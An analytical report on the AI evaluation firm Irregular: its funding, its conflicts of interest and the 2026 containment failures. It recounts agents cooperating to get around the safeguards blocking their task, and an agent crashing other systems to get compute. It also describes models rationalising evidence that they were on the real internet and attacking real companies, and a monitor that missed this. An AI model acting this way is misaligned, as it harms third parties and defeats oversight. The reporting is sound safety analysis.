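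Venture capital also raises the standard for success. A lab of 50 people that earned a steady profit by testing every important model would arguably be excellent for safety but disappointing for Sequoia. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, has said he looks for Israeli companies that will reach valuations of tens of billions of dollars. When Ynetnews asked whether Irregular was on its way to such a valuation, Lahav replied, "That is our desire." He and Nevo can put safety first in any particular decision, but they have promised their investors a company much bigger than a testing lab.

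In late 2025 Lahav said that Irregular's existing money would last a long time and that he saw no immediate strategic value in raising more. Within a year the company was negotiating another round. Neither founder has explained the change, but the valuation on offer may have been reason enough.

### What changed with the name

Lahav says the company chose its new name because "irregular times" require irregular companies. The company changed how it described its work more than it changed the work itself.

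The best record of the earlier strategy is an undated test copy of Pattern Labs' careers page. It probably dates from around early 2025, because an advertisement Pattern Labs (2025) placed that February describes the cyber researcher's job in similar terms. Pattern Labs called itself a start-up working on "AI risk evaluation and mitigation", with a mission to "solve AI security". Its researchers were to measure models' hacking abilities and protect model weights. They would study questions such as whether an AI could find and exploit zero-days, which Irregular has since answered by testing GPT-6 Astra. Others would work on loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. A technical policy researcher would write proposals for governments and developers, including on which requests a model should refuse.

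In its September 2025 launch statement, Irregular presented itself differently: "This is not about governance or theory, it's about practical tools". The statement does not mention loss of control either. But Irregular also takes credit there for helping to set the agenda for "global AI security policy" through the report with RAND, and in March 2026 it was hiring for policy again. The job advertisement, *Technical Policy Researcher* (2026), repeats the Pattern Labs description almost word for word under the new name. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* summarises the job as developing "evidence-based governance recommendations". The launch line looks like a message for investors and business customers, who might otherwise have taken Irregular for a think tank.

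The founders returned to the subject of control even sooner. In October 2025 Lahav told Sequoia Capital that security might soon become "an issue of reliability and control", and by 2026 the founders were telling CTech that cybersecurity was becoming a problem of controlling AI systems themselves. In one of their experiments, two agents identified the safeguards that were blocking their task and together found a way around them.

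Lahav told Ynetnews about a customer, an AI company he did not name, that called Irregular's team to the United States because its internal systems had collapsed. By his account, an agent had been given a defensive task and too little computing power. It first tried to obtain more, then overloaded the other processes until they crashed, assuming this would free up resources. A security team looking for an intruder or a conventional software flaw would have missed the cause, because there was neither. The example shows why Lahav no longer sees a sharp line between security and control.

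Pattern Labs wanted to sell products before it took venture money, and was already telling job applicants that they would help with "the products we're building". That ambition grew, as the trademark filings roughly show. The 2024 application for Pattern Labs covers almost only consulting. The application for Irregular, from July 2025, two months before the launch, adds downloadable software, software that customers use online, and monitoring computer systems for intruders. Lawyers draft these lists broadly (both include consulting on genetic science), so they show what the company wanted to be free to sell rather than what it sells.

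The clearest addition to the company's work is helping to train models, which Nevo mentioned to Globes in 2026. Neither the Pattern Labs careers page nor the launch statement mentions it. Pattern Labs had planned something similar, advising developers on what their models should refuse, but the developers would have done the training. Nevo did not say which models Irregular helps train or how much it contributes. If it also evaluates any of those models, it is now partly testing its own work.

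## Can a company paid by AI developers be relied on to test them?

Irregular gets most of its income from the companies whose models it tests, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Many securities with top ratings later failed. No evidence has emerged that Irregular has softened a result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

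### The conflict of interest

Irregular can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent, and no developer would hand over a model with its safeguards reduced unless the tester had signed a contract. This explains why Irregular signs contracts with developers, but not why it charges them, since METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has tested unreleased models for free.

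The fee matters more because so few customers pay it. Irregular names four developers as customers, so if they all paid the same, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income from developers. But the four are rivals, and if OpenAI learned that Irregular had rated Google's model too favourably, it would have reason to distrust everything else Irregular told it. Developers also depend on Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* relays CNBC's view that only a few organisations can run advanced cyber tests of AI models, among them Irregular, METR and Apollo Research. A developer that dropped Irregular over a harsh result would have few alternatives. Irregular's government contracts give it a little more freedom, though they bring in less money.

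Developers have their own reasons to want accurate results. If Irregular judged a model harmless and criminals then used it to shut down a hospital, the developer would face the lawsuits. This is a good reason to expect honest private reports, but the developer may still prefer to keep embarrassing results from the public.

Confidentiality agreements help Irregular test the AI developers that pay it. It has still published unwelcome findings, such as its warning about GPT-6 Astra, but readers can't tell what the agreements kept it from publishing.

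Irregular's plan to sell defences also creates a temptation to exaggerate the dangers of AI, because frightened customers buy more security. This doesn't cancel out the temptation to go easy on the developers who pay for testing. A firm could profit from both by playing down the risks of a customer's latest model while exaggerating those of AI in general.

There is some evidence that Irregular does not exaggerate the dangers of AI. In 2025 it concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not pose a significant risk as hacking tools, although OpenAI would also have wanted that answer. In August 2026, while it was receiving heavy news coverage, Irregular published a position paper stressing what models still do badly. Nevo summarized the position in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, saying that AI matches the best researchers at sophisticated attacks but is "at the level of a child"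 at simpler things.

### Investors with shares in the developers

Thrive Capital, which was in talks to invest in Irregular in September 2026, led OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. Sequoia Capital, already a shareholder in Irregular, has also invested in OpenAI.

Suppose a fund owns $2 billion of shares in a developer and $100 million of shares in Irregular. A damaging report that took 5% off the developer's value would cost the fund as much as losing its entire stake in Irregular. Such a fund might want Irregular to soften its criticism of that developer, and perhaps to criticize its competitors more bluntly.

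Neither fund is known to have tried to influence a test, and a fund with a large stake in a developer would also lose heavily if that developer released something disastrous. Still, Irregular could reduce the problem by publishing which of its investors own shares in its customers and keeping test results from those investors. It does not appear to have announced either policy.

### How other evaluators are paid

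METR relies mainly on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Its donors may have leanings of their own, since most people who give to an AI safety organisation are already worried about AI.

METR also publishes under its own name. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of its models committing sabotage. METR published a review that covered the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and found the removals justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular could copy this by stating in each assessment what the customer asked it to leave out, and why.

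Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It can therefore have much the same conflict of interest as Irregular. Some of its findings reach the public through the developers' own documents. Meta published one that was awkward for it, reporting that Apollo had found Muse Spark, a Meta model, more likely to notice that it was being tested than any model Apollo had seen before.

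British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need the developers' money. But it does need their cooperation to test models before release, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may be reluctant to criticize them. All three alternatives face some pressure, but METR and the institute don't face the pressure that comes from charging the companies they test.

### The 2026 incidents

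Irregular's most serious failure so far was in 2026, when it failed to contain models from all four developers during its tests and they broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic was the first to disclose such incidents, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had gained access to a real organisation's systems. It counted these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same target. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case on 4 August. Meta disclosed one the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with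 a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | When it happened | What it disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 30 July, revised in September | January, and from April | Four incidents, seven runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not given | One real website |
| Meta | 5 August | Early July | One outside organisation |
| Google | 18 September | May | Three companies |

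Adding up each developer's victims would overcount them, because models from different developers attacked the same website. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Meta's model changed a website's database. Google said its incidents did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

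OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was a different event, which happened in OpenAI's own testing. Its models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed environment, whereas in Irregular's tests the way out was already open. Frenkel, in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, treats the Hugging Face breach as one of Irregular's failures, but OpenAI describes the two as separate. The two are linked because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

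### Who was responsible for what

Irregular built the test environments and left them connected to the internet. In one scenario, it also gave the fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. Irregular says it normally checks for this but missed a little-known site. It gave the models the correct internal addresses for the simulated target, and in nearly all runs the models kept to them.

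Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. Anthropic also monitored these tests too loosely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and that its earlier security drive had missed, "above all", outside evaluations. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for these tests, which typically do use the internet.

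Lahav said on 3 November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg. He also cited time pressure. The fix was apparently quick once someone found the fault, but Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, so the tests had been reaching real systems for about six months. Anthropic found its first three cases within a day of starting to look, and told Irregular on 27 July.

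The models' behaviour was also partly to blame. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). It withdrew that assessment in September, after re-running parts of the tests with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It now thinks the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet and were reckless in pursuing the task. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company must be part of the exercise.

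Irregular had been milder about the same incident. In August it wrote that the attacks revealed nothing particularly notable about the behaviour of any specific model. Anthropic had said much the same in July, and Irregular was writing before the deeper analysis, so it may not have been going easy on a customer. Still, it is uncomfortable that Anthropic eventually published a harsher judgement of its own model than the outside tester had.

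### One issue, but how many incidents?

Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that it fixed this issue before the first disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents arose in a different scenario. The accounts agree only if the issue is the open connection, because the duplicated name explains only some of the attacks, including the four runs that hit one company.

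In early August, the news site The Record asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details" (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) confirms that Google was told then. So Irregular almost certainly knew of a fourth affected customer when The Record asked.

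Irregular's August account was also misleading on this point. Irregular wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", though Google had made none. Elsewhere in the account it wrote "some of the relevant parties", which was accurate. Google didn't think the incidents required public disclosure, and confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Confidentiality probably prevented Irregular from naming Google, but Irregular could have left out the word "all" without doing so.

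For about six weeks, the public believed that three developers were involved when there were four. This is the best evidence for the objection that Irregular isn't independent, and it concerns what Irregular disclosed rather than how it scored a model. A tester that didn't depend on Google's business might have been more willing to say that the list was incomplete.

Irregular also says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count works out at about 1 in 23,500, though its total probably includes tests by other organisations. Rates this low still matter because Irregular runs thousands of simulations for each job. At 1 in 20,000, a job of 5,000 runs would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one attack on a real system, and four developers need such jobs several times a year.

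### What the companies changed

Irregular disabled the faulty test, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It says it will document each test's setup with the customer and keep checking fictional names, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a better way to contain them. Cutting off access makes the tests safer but less realistic. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but had not given a publication date as of early November.

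Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under stricter conditions. Anthropic now asks evaluators to do the following:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape the environment under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Check that the challenge can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
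- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.
- Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

The last of these is simple and probably important. A false description gives a model reason to conclude that a real website is a simulation, whereas an instruction applies whether or not the description is true.

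Monitoring will not catch everything. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type missed the incident that worried the company most. That monitor reads the model's reasoning, which led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information. This is far more open than Irregular's customers usually are in public, but the agreement concerns Anthropic's incidents. Irregular does not appear to have invited anyone to investigate its environments across all four customers.

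### Why the customers stayed

Nevo said that Irregular had lost no clients, but he said so before Google's disclosure. He also told Globes that clients want Irregular to lead joint research on what to do next. Other evidence partly supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with Irregular, and Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models* noted that none of the three developers then involved had announced a change.

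The customers may have stayed because they judged the error forgivable, or because they had few alternatives. They also shared the blame, and a developer that hadn't checked Irregular's work would look inconsistent if it fired Irregular for failing to check. Their decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of how good Irregular's controls were. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

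The organisations that the models attacked had no say in this. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Record asked Irregular and the three developers whether any victims were considering legal action and whether police had been in touch, but got no answer. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta about its own containment and monitoring. Questioning the developer seems right, since it chooses the tester and supplies the model, but nobody has a clear duty to inspect the tester.

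### A shared supplier

Constantin argues that this was largely one problem at one supplier, not four developers separately losing control of four models, which would have been a story about what AI can do. Anthropic's later findings about its models' behaviour complicate that argument, but the point about the supplier holds. If each developer had used a different evaluator, one evaluator's bad configuration would have affected only one developer. Sharing an evaluator did help once Anthropic found the fault, because Irregular could warn the other developers within days. With separate evaluators, each developer would have had to find its own problem.

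### Did venture funding cause it?

The incidents don't show that venture capital made Irregular careless. A non-profit can also leave a connection open or fail to check a name, and a government body had trouble in the same month. In an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute began on 25 July, models went beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access but hadn't clearly told the models how they could use it.

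However, the institute's security monitoring picked up the problem after three days, and staff contained it within about an hour, while Irregular learned of its problem from a customer after about six months. The institute may have had better monitoring, or its problem may have been easier to spot because its models caused unusual data transfers. One comparison can't separate the effect of funding from the other differences between a government institute and a start-up.

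The time pressure Lahav mentioned is more plausibly linked to commercial incentives. A non-profit testing a model just before release would face the same deadline of two or three days, but it could refuse the job without losing revenue. A company with four big customers and investors expecting rapid growth would find it harder to ask for another week. Neither Lahav nor the developers have said whether Irregular ever asked for more time.
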